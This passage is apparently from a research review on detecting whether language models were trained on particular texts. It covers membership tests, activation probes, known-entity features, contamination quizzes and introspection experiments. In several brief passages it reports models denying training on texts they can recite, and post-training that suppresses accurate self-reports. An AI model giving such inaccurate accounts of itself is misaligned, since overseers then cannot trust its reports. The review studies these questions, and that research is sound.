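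CroissantLLM's larger training set doesn't explain why its repeated sequences were harder to detect than repeated texts in the Hubble models. CroissantLLM trained on each book twice, so a sequence with 1,000 copies came up about once in every 1.5 billion tokens. A text with 64 copies came up less often in the Hubble model's training, about once in every 8 billion tokens, but was far easier to detect. Model size probably explains some of the difference, and the kind of text may matter too.

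Asking a model to recite a text is a less reliable test of exposure. *Apertus* (2025) reports on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose developers took steps to prevent recitation. The developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times, but the models' continuations resembled the originals no more than they resembled unrelated books. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) again found the opposite error, in which a model completes word for word a text it never saw, after researchers removed 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data and retrained the model.

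### A training run and its twin

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared two versions of OLMo 2 1B whose training data differ only in a small set of documents. They reran pretraining on the last 50 billion tokens in the original order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The comparison model was the developers' original, which had seen neither document in any pair.

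For each document d, they measured how much lower the average loss L was in the new model:

gain(d) = L_twin(d) − L_new(d)

The effect of exposure is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's gain. It averaged 0.0221 over the 4,832 pairs with a single exposure and no long overlap with earlier training data, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable.

The partners, research papers that the new model had never trained on, also gained 0.0421 on average, apparently because the inserted papers made the model better at predicting research papers in general. Having trained on a particular paper added only 0.0232, so exposure to similar texts changed the predictions more than exposure to the exact text did.

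A membership test that used the twin for comparison had an AUC of 0.767 after one exposure. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it detected only 3.8% of the seen documents. If the model had seen 100 of 1,000 documents, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about nine. A score that adjusts each token's result, used with a separate threshold for each source, raised the share detected to 31.4%.

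An outsider wouldn't have the exact twin, but a model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well. Tests with no second model stayed within 0.07 of chance, in line with the Hubble results for one copy. The effect grew in proportion to the number of exposures, and the test with the twin began to find most papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. Pooling also helps, since with 13 matched pairs Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

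### When the exposure happened

Timing matters in pretraining, as it does in *Fresh in Memory*. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates, and by the end of training these documents had kept at most 21% of their peak effect. In the Hubble suite, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training left no sign of memorisation in the final model, while texts inserted only in the last quarter left more than texts spread over the whole run. In *Apertus*, by contrast, passages from the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to be memorised better than later ones, but its developers call this only a potential effect.

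All these pretraining results come from the models' outputs or token probabilities. No published study seems to have trained activation probes on the texts inserted in the Hubble models, although the models are well suited to this and are public, as is the record of how often each text appeared. A probe trained to separate texts with one copy from texts with none should score 0.5 on the model that was trained on neither, and a score above 0.58 on the other model would mean that the probe had found information the output tests missed. Wei and colleagues also released four models that differ in which quarter of pretraining included the inserted texts, and these could be used to look for the recency direction in shuffled, ordinary training data.

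## Having seen a query and knowing the answer

Training on a text once may change a model too little for it to recall a fact from that text. A model can also correctly answer some questions whose answers were not in its training data. In the examples below, "seen" means that the training data contained the fact in some wording, and "known" means that the model answers correctly.

| | Known | Not known |
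|---|---|---|
| Seen | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony? |
| Unseen | What is 48,317 + 26,905? | Who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 2026 ceremony? |

The 1968 question comes from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). The answer, Rod Steiger, is easy to find on the web and was probably in Qwen3-1.7B's training data, but the model confidently names another actor. Calling this fact forgotten is slightly imprecise, since the model may never have learned it well enough to recall it. The sum is very unlikely to be in any training data, but a capable model can calculate the answer, 75,222. Llama 2 came out years before the 2026 ceremony, so it can only guess who won.

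Many benchmarks combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cut-off. The questions a model has seen are then nearly the same as those it can answer, so a probe for whether it has seen a question will look like a probe for whether it knows the answer. Kazei therefore added 153 obscure questions about the past to a set of 784. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those about events after the cut-off.

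The model refused to answer 147 questions, all about events after the cut-off. It answered all 296 older questions and got 156 of them wrong. Nearly all the later questions name a year, so its refusals seem to depend more on the year in the question than on whether it can answer.

### Predicting hallucinations from the query

In their second experiment, Ji and colleagues examined whether a model knows the answer to a query. They had Llama-2-7B respond to queries from over 700 datasets covering 15 types of task, such as question answering, translation and summarisation. They then trained a probe to predict, from the activation at the query's last token, whether the response would be a hallucination.

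Three automatic measures provided the labels. A separate classifier judged whether the response was logically consistent with a reference answer or the material in the query. Rouge-L measured how much of the reference's wording the response repeated in the same order, and QuestEval used question answering to compare the content. A response counted as faithful if the classifier found entailment and both other scores were above their medians, and as hallucinated if the classifier found no entailment and both scores were below their medians.

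This rule gives no label to mixed cases, such as a correct answer in unusual words. Ji and colleagues apparently left these out, which would make the rest easier to classify. The labels also measure how much an answer differs from a reference answer, and an answer can differ without being made up. Title writing had the highest hallucination rate of any task, which Ji and colleagues attribute to titles having no single right answer.

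The probe averaged 84.32% accuracy. It reached 96.00% on number conversion but only 76.90% on translation and 74.22% on dialogue. A threshold on the query's perplexity did much worse on translation (50.36%) but reached 92.08% on turning data into text.

The study had no text-only baseline, which could have done well. The translation task alone combines 394 datasets, with pairs such as English to Spanish and Urdu to Malayalam. Llama-2-7B is presumably much better at English to Spanish, so a classifier that only recognised the languages might predict many of the labels.

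The probe also transferred poorly between tasks. When Ji and colleagues trained it on question answering, it was 73.3% accurate on new question-answering datasets and 65.1% on translation. When they trained it on translation, it was 73.8% accurate on new translation datasets but only 37.5% on question answering. The 37.5% could mean that the signal was reversed, but a probe would also get that score by giving every query the same label if 62.5% of the queries had the other label. Either way, this probe had not learned a general sign that the model knows an answer. The activations might still contain one, because a probe can rely on task-specific clues when those are easier to learn.

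### Another model's activations do nearly as well

Ji and colleagues also tried to predict Llama-2's hallucinations from the activations of Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. They presumably trained new probes, since the numbers in the two models' activations don't correspond.

| Task | Llama-2's own activations | Mistral's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Question answering | 82.6% | 81.0% |
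| Summarisation | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Translation | 76.9% | 73.1% |

Llama-2's own activations were best on every task, as Ji and colleagues emphasise, but they beat Mistral's by at most 3.8 percentage points, and Ji and colleagues don't report the uncertainty of this difference. If half of the responses were hallucinations, Mistral's activations provided between 86% and 95% of the gain over guessing that Llama-2's provided.

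Mistral's activations can contain information about Llama-2's errors only through the text of the query and what the two models share. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how difficult the query is for any model of this kind. Exposure could still matter, because both models presumably trained on similar web text, and a fact that is rare on the web is hard for both. The control suggests only that most of the signal isn't specific to Llama-2's own training.

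More recent work with similar controls supports the same conclusion. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. It used probes to predict the weaknesses particular to each model before the model answered any questions. Across 31 kinds of task, the probes found nothing particular to the model. Across different image conditions, they succeeded for one model, with a partial correlation of 0.44. However, probes on two other models' activations reached 0.35 and 0.33 when predicting that first model's weaknesses, a difference within the margin of error.

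*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) instead added question difficulty to the baseline. With this baseline, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would get right. They still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty doesn't vary.

Language models may differ in whether their activations reveal more about correctness than the question itself does. Kazei compared probes for correctness with four baselines that used only the question's text and category. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and trailed it by 2.5 points on the obscure ones, but neither difference is distinguishable from noise. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions, and it kept most of its accuracy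 above guessing when transferred between datasets. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise get confidently wrong, which might explain the difference between the models. However, the question's text is a weaker baseline than another model's activations, so part of Llama's lead could still reflect question difficulty.

### The same control for seen and unseen queries

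Ji and colleagues didn't apply the cross-model control to their BBC headlines, where the choice of second model matters more. Mistral-7B came out in 2023, so, like Llama-2, it could have seen the 2020 headlines but not the 2024 ones. A probe on Mistral could therefore succeed because the two sets of headlines differ in their text or because Mistral had seen only the earlier set. The table lists the possible results for three kinds of second model, with a new probe trained on each.

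| What the second model has seen | New probe scores about 80% | New probe scores about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines from both years | The text alone could explain the original result | The original result probably depended on exposure |
| Headlines from neither year | The text alone could explain the original result | Exposure may matter, or the older model represents the text less well |
| Only the 2020 headlines | Text and exposure both remain possible | The signal is particular to Llama-2 |

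Suppose a model with equal exposure to both years got an intermediate score, such as 72%. If its activations represent the text as well as Llama-2's do, about 22 of the original 30 points above chance would be due to the text and at most about eight to exposure.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for individual features in the activations that respond to whether a model knows about a person or thing. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of directions from a large fixed dictionary:

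x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active for any token. The experimenters found the relevant features as follows:

1. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as who directed a film.
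2. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.
3. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names. This was done at the name's last token.
4. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, and found a feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction.

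Step 4 favours general features. One that scores 0.9 on films and 0.1 on cities loses to one that scores 0.5 on everything.

The labels in step 2 describe what the model can recall, so a player whose page it saw in training but can't recall counts as unknown. The features also can't indicate whether the model has seen a particular question, because the activation at the player's name can't depend on words that come after it, such as "born" in "When was the player Wilson Brown born?"

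Ferrando and colleagues came closest to testing exposure when they tested 283 songs released after the models' cut-off. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known feature on 6%. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 55% and 22%. The unknown feature would miss almost half of the songs if it were used as a test for unseen ones. Some misses are understandable, because a new song can share its title with an old one.

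They also considered whether the features only reflect how predictable a token is. "James" is easy to predict after "LeBron", and the last word of an unfamiliar name isn't. Across ordinary web text, the known feature's strength in Gemma 2 2B had a correlation of only 0.067 with the token's probability, which they call negligible. However, the feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't have a large correlation unless the difference is enormous. For a feature that is simply on or off, a share q of active tokens and a correlation r imply a difference of

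r / √(q(1 − q))

standard deviations between active and inactive tokens. With these numbers it is about 0.87, which is a large difference. Predictability may therefore explain part of what the known feature responds to. The unknown feature had a correlation of zero, so the objection is weaker there.

### What steering the features does

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't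 exist. Removing the unknown direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

The steering also changed how the model retrieved facts. Some attention heads normally copy a person's attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for famous people. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and the known feature didn't reduce refusals in Llama 3.1 8B.

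These results show that the direction can control refusals, but not whether the model normally uses it to do so. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B. It first confirmed the original findings. The known feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.874 and the unknown feature with 0.745, and steering with the unknown feature raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

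They then set the unknown feature, only at the name, to a value near the top of its normal range. The share of declined questions rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature far above its normal range raised the share by 12 points.

In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities. The model declined to answer the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown feature's value from the unknown entity to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that difference, an effect that isn't distinguishable from zero.

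The known feature did no better at explaining factual recall. The model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias like "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known feature recovered none.

A representation of familiarity spread over more than one feature may still influence refusals. Che and Li also used the direction between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying an entity's position along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, copying reproduced 27% of the difference and removal eliminated 61%.

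Kazei found another reason for caution about steering. A refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B seems to affect how an answer begins rather than what the model knows. Pushing the model's activations along this direction could make every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third became real refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact.

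### Familiar names without reliable facts

A model can represent a name as familiar and still get the facts wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every model. A simpler measure, how concentrated the activations were, also separated famous names from obscure real ones with an AUC of at least 0.96, so the odd look of invented names probably doesn't explain the whole result.

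The smallest model's activations distinguished these groups about as well as the largest model's, but its answers were far worse. Each model answered a question about every famous athlete five times. When all five answers had to be correct under a strict standard, the models succeeded on 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes, from smallest to largest. Under a more lenient standard for judging the answers, they succeeded on 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete but made up achievements. The models refused only twice in 2,520 responses about real and invented athletes.

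A model can also know the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, then tested them separately on the two facts that decided each answer. For one version of Claude, about 61% of the wrong choices were on questions where it got both facts right, so even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would not have caught those errors.

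### How training frequency shows in activations

Famous and obscure names differ mainly in how often they appear in training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how such counts relate to the way a model represents facts. They studied relations like the one between a country and its capital, and tested whether a single linear formula could approximate the model's computation for every pair in a relation:

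o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject ("France") at a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The matrix W and the vector b come from eight example pairs. The experimenters tested the formula by using it to calculate a change to s that should make the model predict a different object. For example, an edit succeeded if the model then predicted that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

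Merullo and colleagues counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the roughly 2 trillion training tokens of the OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with its causality score. Scores above 0.9 were typical once pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in training a relation reached that average count.

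The counts are averages over whole relations, so they don't show whether a model has seen a particular fact. A model can also answer correctly when the causality score is low. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, and the score for that relation was 44%. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples.

The experimenters also used measures of how well the linear formula worked to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data. For relations not used to fit the estimator, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When an estimator fitted on OLMo was applied to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were that close, compared with 42% for an estimator that used only answer probabilities and accuracy. When the estimators were fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the figures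 were 49% and 41%. Estimates of how often a subject and object occurred together were barely better than always guessing the average.

Single estimates can be far off. The method estimated that "Princess Diana" appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when it used the pair Prince William and Princess Diana, and 131 times when it used Prince Harry and Princess Diana. The true count was 27,094. The method may be useful for roughly estimating how much a model trained on a subject, but it can't detect a single exposure. No one seems to have directly replicated the frequency result yet.

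A model can also use frequency to answer correctly without knowing the fact. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the log of a country's area and the log of the number of times it appears in OLMo 2's training data. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore do fairly well by choosing the one that appeared more often in its training data. It would fail on France and Mongolia, since Mongolia is larger but presumably appears less often.

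### What a familiarity signal is evidence of

A difference in activations between familiar and unfamiliar queries could reflect at least four things, and each requires a different test.

The best evidence on exposure comes from experiments that control what the model sees in training, such as the one in which never-seen names lay at one end of the recency direction. The studies of famous and obscure names can't establish exposure, because the model may have seen both groups.

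They are better evidence of how often a name appeared in training than of whether it appeared at all. With public training data, an experimenter could separate the two by testing whether a probe can distinguish names that never appear from names that appear one to five times, and names that appear five times from names that appear 5,000 times. If the probe succeeds only on the second comparison, it detects frequency and is weak evidence of whether the model has seen a name at all.

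Confidence is how strongly the model favours its own next words. It tends to rise with exposure but can be high when the model is wrong. The five most confident invented answers that Kazei lists had an average probability of about 0.95 per token. An experimenter can check for the effect of confidence by balancing the two groups on it, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did.

A query is easy if most comparable models would answer it correctly, either because the fact is common or because the answer can be worked out. The second model's activations can be used to test for this, and on that evidence ease is the most likely explanation for most of Ji and colleagues' hallucination result. It is harder to tell what Ferrando and colleagues' features represent, because their labels are based on correct answers, which depend on frequency and ease as well as exposure, and no one seems to have tested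 the features on names with randomly assigned exposure.

For news headlines, the most useful test would separate exposure to a story from familiarity with the people in it. For example, the seen headlines could come from old stories about village councillors and the unseen ones from new stories about famous footballers. A probe that detects exposure to the story would sort these correctly, while one that detects familiar names would mislabel most of them.

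## Whether the model itself can report what it has seen

Even a probe that passed that test would not show that the model can tell seen headlines from unseen ones. Three more conditions have to hold before it makes sense to say that the model can tell:

1. The information reaches the output. When someone asks the model whether it trained on a text, its answers differ between seen and unseen texts.
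2. The report depends on the internal signal. If an experimenter changes the signal but not the text, the answer changes too.
3. Nobody could get the answer by reasoning from the text alone, for instance from a date or from how famous the text is.

Testing the first condition takes unseen texts as well as seen ones. If the model answers yes for a share h of the seen texts and a share f of the unseen ones, and the two groups are the same size, its accuracy is

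1/2 + (h − f)/2

A model that always answers yes gets every seen text right, but h and f are then both 1 and its accuracy is 50%.

The first two conditions resemble the accuracy and grounding criteria for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). If a model describes itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to, the description is accurate but not grounded. The same could be true of a model that states its training cut-off.

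Lindsey adds two stricter criteria. The model must not infer its state from its own earlier output, and it must represent the state internally before putting it into words. A model that recites a passage and concludes from the recitation that it was trained on the passage would fail the first criterion, even if its answer is correct and useful. The third condition in the list matters less in Lindsey's experiments, which change a model's activations while the text stays the same. For training exposure, it is probably the hardest of the three to meet.

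### Three hard cases

A model can correctly report that it has not seen a text by using a date in the text. Suppose its training data ends in 2025, and someone asks whether it trained on the invented headline "Lisbon tram drivers open 2026 pay talks". The model correctly answers no, but it could have inferred this from the year alone. An experimenter can test for this by changing 2026 to 2019. The new headline was not in the training data either, so if the model now answers yes, it was relying on the year.

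An invented headline about a strike in March 2019 is a harder test, because a model that reasons from dates will wrongly claim to have seen it. Even a correct "no" is weak evidence, since a model that says no whenever it doesn't recognize a story would be right about the invented strike but wrong about an obscure court case it did train on. The test therefore needs to mix invented headlines with real ones from the same month, some of them in the training data and some not. The question also has to be specific about what the model might have seen, since it may have trained on many stories about Lisbon's trams.

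In the third case, a model can recite a text but denies having trained on it. Recitation is good but not conclusive evidence of exposure to the text or its near-copies. If the model did train on the text, its denial is false, but this doesn't show whether the model can't report the exposure or learned in fine-tuning to give that answer.

Whether a model reveals what it has seen can depend heavily on its developers. In *Data Contamination Quiz*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the beginning of a benchmark item to complete. The June 2023 version could complete it, but the November version often declined, which they attribute to new safety mechanisms. A multiple-choice test still found signs of memorisation in both versions, so a refusal or a denial is weak evidence about what a model retains.

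### Yes-or-no questions

The best-known yes-or-no result in this area comes from Ji and colleagues, who used it as a comparison for their hallucination probe. They showed Llama-2-7B a query and asked, "Are you capable of providing an accurate response to the query given above?" The model answered yes for 99% of the queries it could answer well, a recall of 99%, but a program that always answered yes would have a recall of 100%. Ji and colleagues call the replies overconfident, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped only slightly.

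This question tests whether a model can answer a query, which is different from whether it saw the query in training. A model should say yes to a new sum it can work out and no to a fact it saw once but can't recall. Ji and colleagues didn't ask Llama-2 whether it had seen the BBC headlines, so we can't compare the probe's 80% with a self-report. Llama-2-7B is also a small model from 2023, so its habit of answering yes is weak evidence of how current models reply.

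Research on such self-assessments goes back at least to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. According to Ji and colleagues, that study also found that estimates of what a model knows transfer poorly from one task to another. It too was about whether a model can answer a question, which the model can judge partly from how hard the question looks.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the question "Have you seen this sentence before", but to ask about examples in the model's prompt rather than its training data. The model still has those examples in its input when it answers, so it can compare the sentence with them directly and doesn't need to have stored anything about it in its weights.

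There seems to be no published study that asks a model "Was this text in your training data?" and scores the answers on matched pretraining texts. The closest work asks the model to pick out a text's original wording.

### Picking out the original wording

Golchin and Surdeanu designed their quiz to detect benchmark items in a model's training data. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes four versions of each item by replacing words with synonyms.
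2. The model under test gets these four rewordings as options A to D and "none of the provided options" as E. It has to pick the one that appears in the named dataset. The right answer is always E, so the other choices reveal which positions the model favours.
3. The experimenters find the positions among A to D that the model chose less than a fifth of the time.
4. They put the original text in one of these positions, repeat the quiz for each of them, and report the highest share of originals picked.

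With 100 items from the news dataset AG News, GPT-4 chose E 71 times and A 29 times, and never chose another option. It chose B 88 times when the experimenters put the originals in position B, but never when they put a new set of rewordings there.

To test the quiz on items they knew each model had or hadn't been trained on, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on 1,000 items from each of two datasets published in 2023. They then quizzed each model on 100 of the items it had trained on and 100 others from the same dataset. The last column uses the formula above, counting an item as "seen" when the model picked the original.

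| Model and dataset | Original picked, seen items | Original picked, unseen items | Accuracy with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70% | 5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85% | 2% | 91.5% |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74% | 2% | 86% |

This is the best evidence so far that information about whether a model has seen an exact text can reach its output. Seen and unseen items came from the same source, so dates and subjects can't explain the gap. When asked to complete the items, the models reproduced at most 1% of the seen ones, so they could recognise far more than they could recite. But the exposure was recent, and the models had trained on a small set of items. A text that appeared once in pretraining would presumably be much harder to recognise.

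Training on a text makes its wording more probable, so the model could succeed at the quiz by choosing the most probable option, without representing anything about its own training. Someone with access to the model's token probabilities could make the same comparison without giving it the quiz.

A model may also prefer the original because it reads better. If one option is "Lisbon tram drivers end strike after nine days of talks" and another is "Lisbon tramway operators conclude walkout following nine days of discussions", most people would guess which one a newspaper printed. Golchin and Surdeanu correct for chance with

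κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of originals picked and pₑ is how often the model chose that position when it contained a rewording. If the model picks 87% of the originals in a position that it otherwise chooses 8% of the time, κ is about 86%. This corrects for a preference for certain positions but not for natural wording.

The effect of natural wording matters most for models whose training data is secret, because researchers usually have no unseen items from the same source for comparison. The quiz's contamination estimates for GPT-4 were 56% to 57% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 43% to 44% on DROP, a reading test. OpenAI had reported overlaps of about 25% and about 21%, respectively. Golchin and Surdeanu take the higher figures as a sign that the quiz finds more contamination. They may be right, because OpenAI's method was approximate, but some of the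 difference could come from GPT-4 choosing the text that sounds most natural.

One possible control is to write matching texts that nobody has published and give the model the same quiz on them. If it picked the unaltered text equally often for both sets of texts, h and f in the formula would be equal, and its preference for the unaltered text would not be evidence of exposure.

That outcome is more likely if a model rarely chooses "none". *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) applies the quiz to 85 combinations of dataset and language. Most models almost never chose "none" in step 2, where it is always correct. A model that always guesses among the wordings will often pick the most natural one. The scores are also noisy. Results for the same English maths problems, filed under two dataset names, differed by 9.7 percentage points on average and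 by up to 23.

### Questioning a model about a person

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model has seen information about an entity in training, rather than a particular text. They give the model a person's name and a few clues, using five kinds of prompt based on methods for interviewing witnesses and suspects. They measure how similar the answers are, and a separate classifier uses these similarities to predict whether the training data contained information about the person. The classifier's AUC was as high as 0.97 for people and lower for organisations.

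Although Zhu and Yang compare the model to an interviewee, they never ask it whether it has seen the person. Instead, a separate classifier decides this from the model's text, much as a probe would from its activations. The result shows that exposure to an entity can affect what a model writes, but it doesn't show that the model can report the exposure.

Their theory also assumes that a model can't produce true facts about someone absent from its training data. This seems too strong, because a model can often guess a person's nationality and occupation from a Portuguese name and a football club. Such guesses would make unseen people look more like seen ones, so a test that depends on this assumption could wrongly classify them as seen.

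### Reports about other internal states

A growing number of studies test whether models can report on their internal states at all. None of them test whether models can report what they saw in training, but they suggest how reliable such reports might be and which controls they need.

Lindsey's main method is to add a known concept to a model's activations. To add the concept of capital letters, for example, the experimenter subtracts the activations for an ordinary text from those for a text in capitals, then adds the difference while the model processes a prompt unrelated to capital letters. In that prompt, the experimenter tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it notices one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey stresses that failures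 are still the norm. In Lindsey's example, the model reported an injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

Another of these experiments came closer to testing whether a model can report where something came from. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later described it as an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report of where the word came from therefore depended on an earlier internal state. But that state arose in the same conversation, whereas exposure to a query during training leaves its trace in the weights, possibly months before anyone asks about it.

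*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured false alarms in similar tests on open models. Before post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant), Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. After post-training, it gave no false alarms and detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. Removing a direction associated with refusals from its activations raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, which increases accuracy from 55% to 78% by the same formula.

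Their explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, which also suppresses some correct reports. The same could be true of the model that recites a text and denies having trained on it. If developers train a model to reply that it can't know what was in its training data, the reply may hide some ability to tell. A simple test would be to remove the refusal direction and ask again about both seen and unseen texts. The unseen texts are needed because a model that refuses less may just say yes more often.

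Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with the model's answers on the same trials. The model reads nine numbered sentences while the experimenters alter its activations for one of them, and then has to say which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a linear probe on OLMo 3 32B was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at the chance level of 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe can therefore find information in a model's activations that the model can't report.

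One failed test doesn't show that a model can't report something. When Rubin and colleagues added vectors to the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. They chose the setting with the higher figure after trying many others. The vectors were also four times as long as a typical activation, presumably a far larger disturbance than the trace of a text that the model saw once.

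The evidence on whether models can describe their own behaviour is mostly negative. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict how they would act in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured behaviour, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, their answers had a correlation of 0.28 with their own behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at 0.35. More capable models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

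*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to respond. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model could then predict its first word when asked, although its training had not included such prediction questions. Because the words were random, general knowledge about AI models cannot explain this. But the model may have produced the word it had learned to give for that prompt without representing its own habits, so the result would not meet Lindsey's strictest criterion.

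Blandfort and Pawar's control would work well for training exposure. Nearly every language model has trained on *Hamlet*, and a model can infer this without using any internal trace. If it is just as accurate when asked what another model has seen, its answers reflect general knowledge about training data. The informative texts are those that only one of the two models trained on.

### Revealing an ability or installing one

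Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the only direct test of whether a model can report something about its own exposure history, and it required extra training. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 invented names and then on 8,000 others. Next, using 80% of the names, they trained it to answer A or B when asked which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the remaining 3,200 names. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain the result.

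The names are random and the extra training didn't include the withheld ones, so the information must already have been in the weights. The experiment revealed it in the sense that the model's own computation carried it to the output.

However, fine-tuning on about 12,800 labelled names also taught the model which internal difference to answer with A and which with B. A probe learns the same thing from the same kind of labels, so the fine-tuning may in effect have built a probe into the model. Before fine-tuning, the difference may not have been connected to any answer about training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use the signal in ordinary operation, and they leave open whether a model could report it without such fine-tuning.

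The amount of training needed would help to settle this. Most of the connection probably existed already if a dozen examples in the prompt are enough, but the training more likely created it if thousands of labelled names are needed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single vector that is added to the model's activations raised the detection of injected concepts by 75 percentage points. The gain held for concepts that weren't used to train the vector, and false alarms did not increase. One fixed vector has little room to store a new skill, which suggests that most of the ability was already present. Nobody seems to have trained such a vector to help a model report its training exposure.

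It would also help to ask the model different questions after training. If it had learned to report its history, and not just to produce two letters, it should be able to say which of two names it saw more recently, or whether it had seen a name at all. The published test covers only the simplest question about when the model saw a name. It doesn't test whether the model can tell seen names from unseen ones, because all the names had appeared in training. Reports about exact texts would probably be less accurate, since probes identified the training stage of an exact question only about 60% of the time.

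The 79.8% result clearly meets the first and third conditions for names, but it is less certain that it meets the second. Because the two groups differ only in stage, the answers must depend on some effect of training, but that effect could again be how well the model recalls facts about a name. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate self-reports relied on information merely correlated with the signal in question. To check for this, an experimenter could move a name's activation along the recency direction without changing how well the model recalls the facts, and see whether the model's answer switches from A to B.

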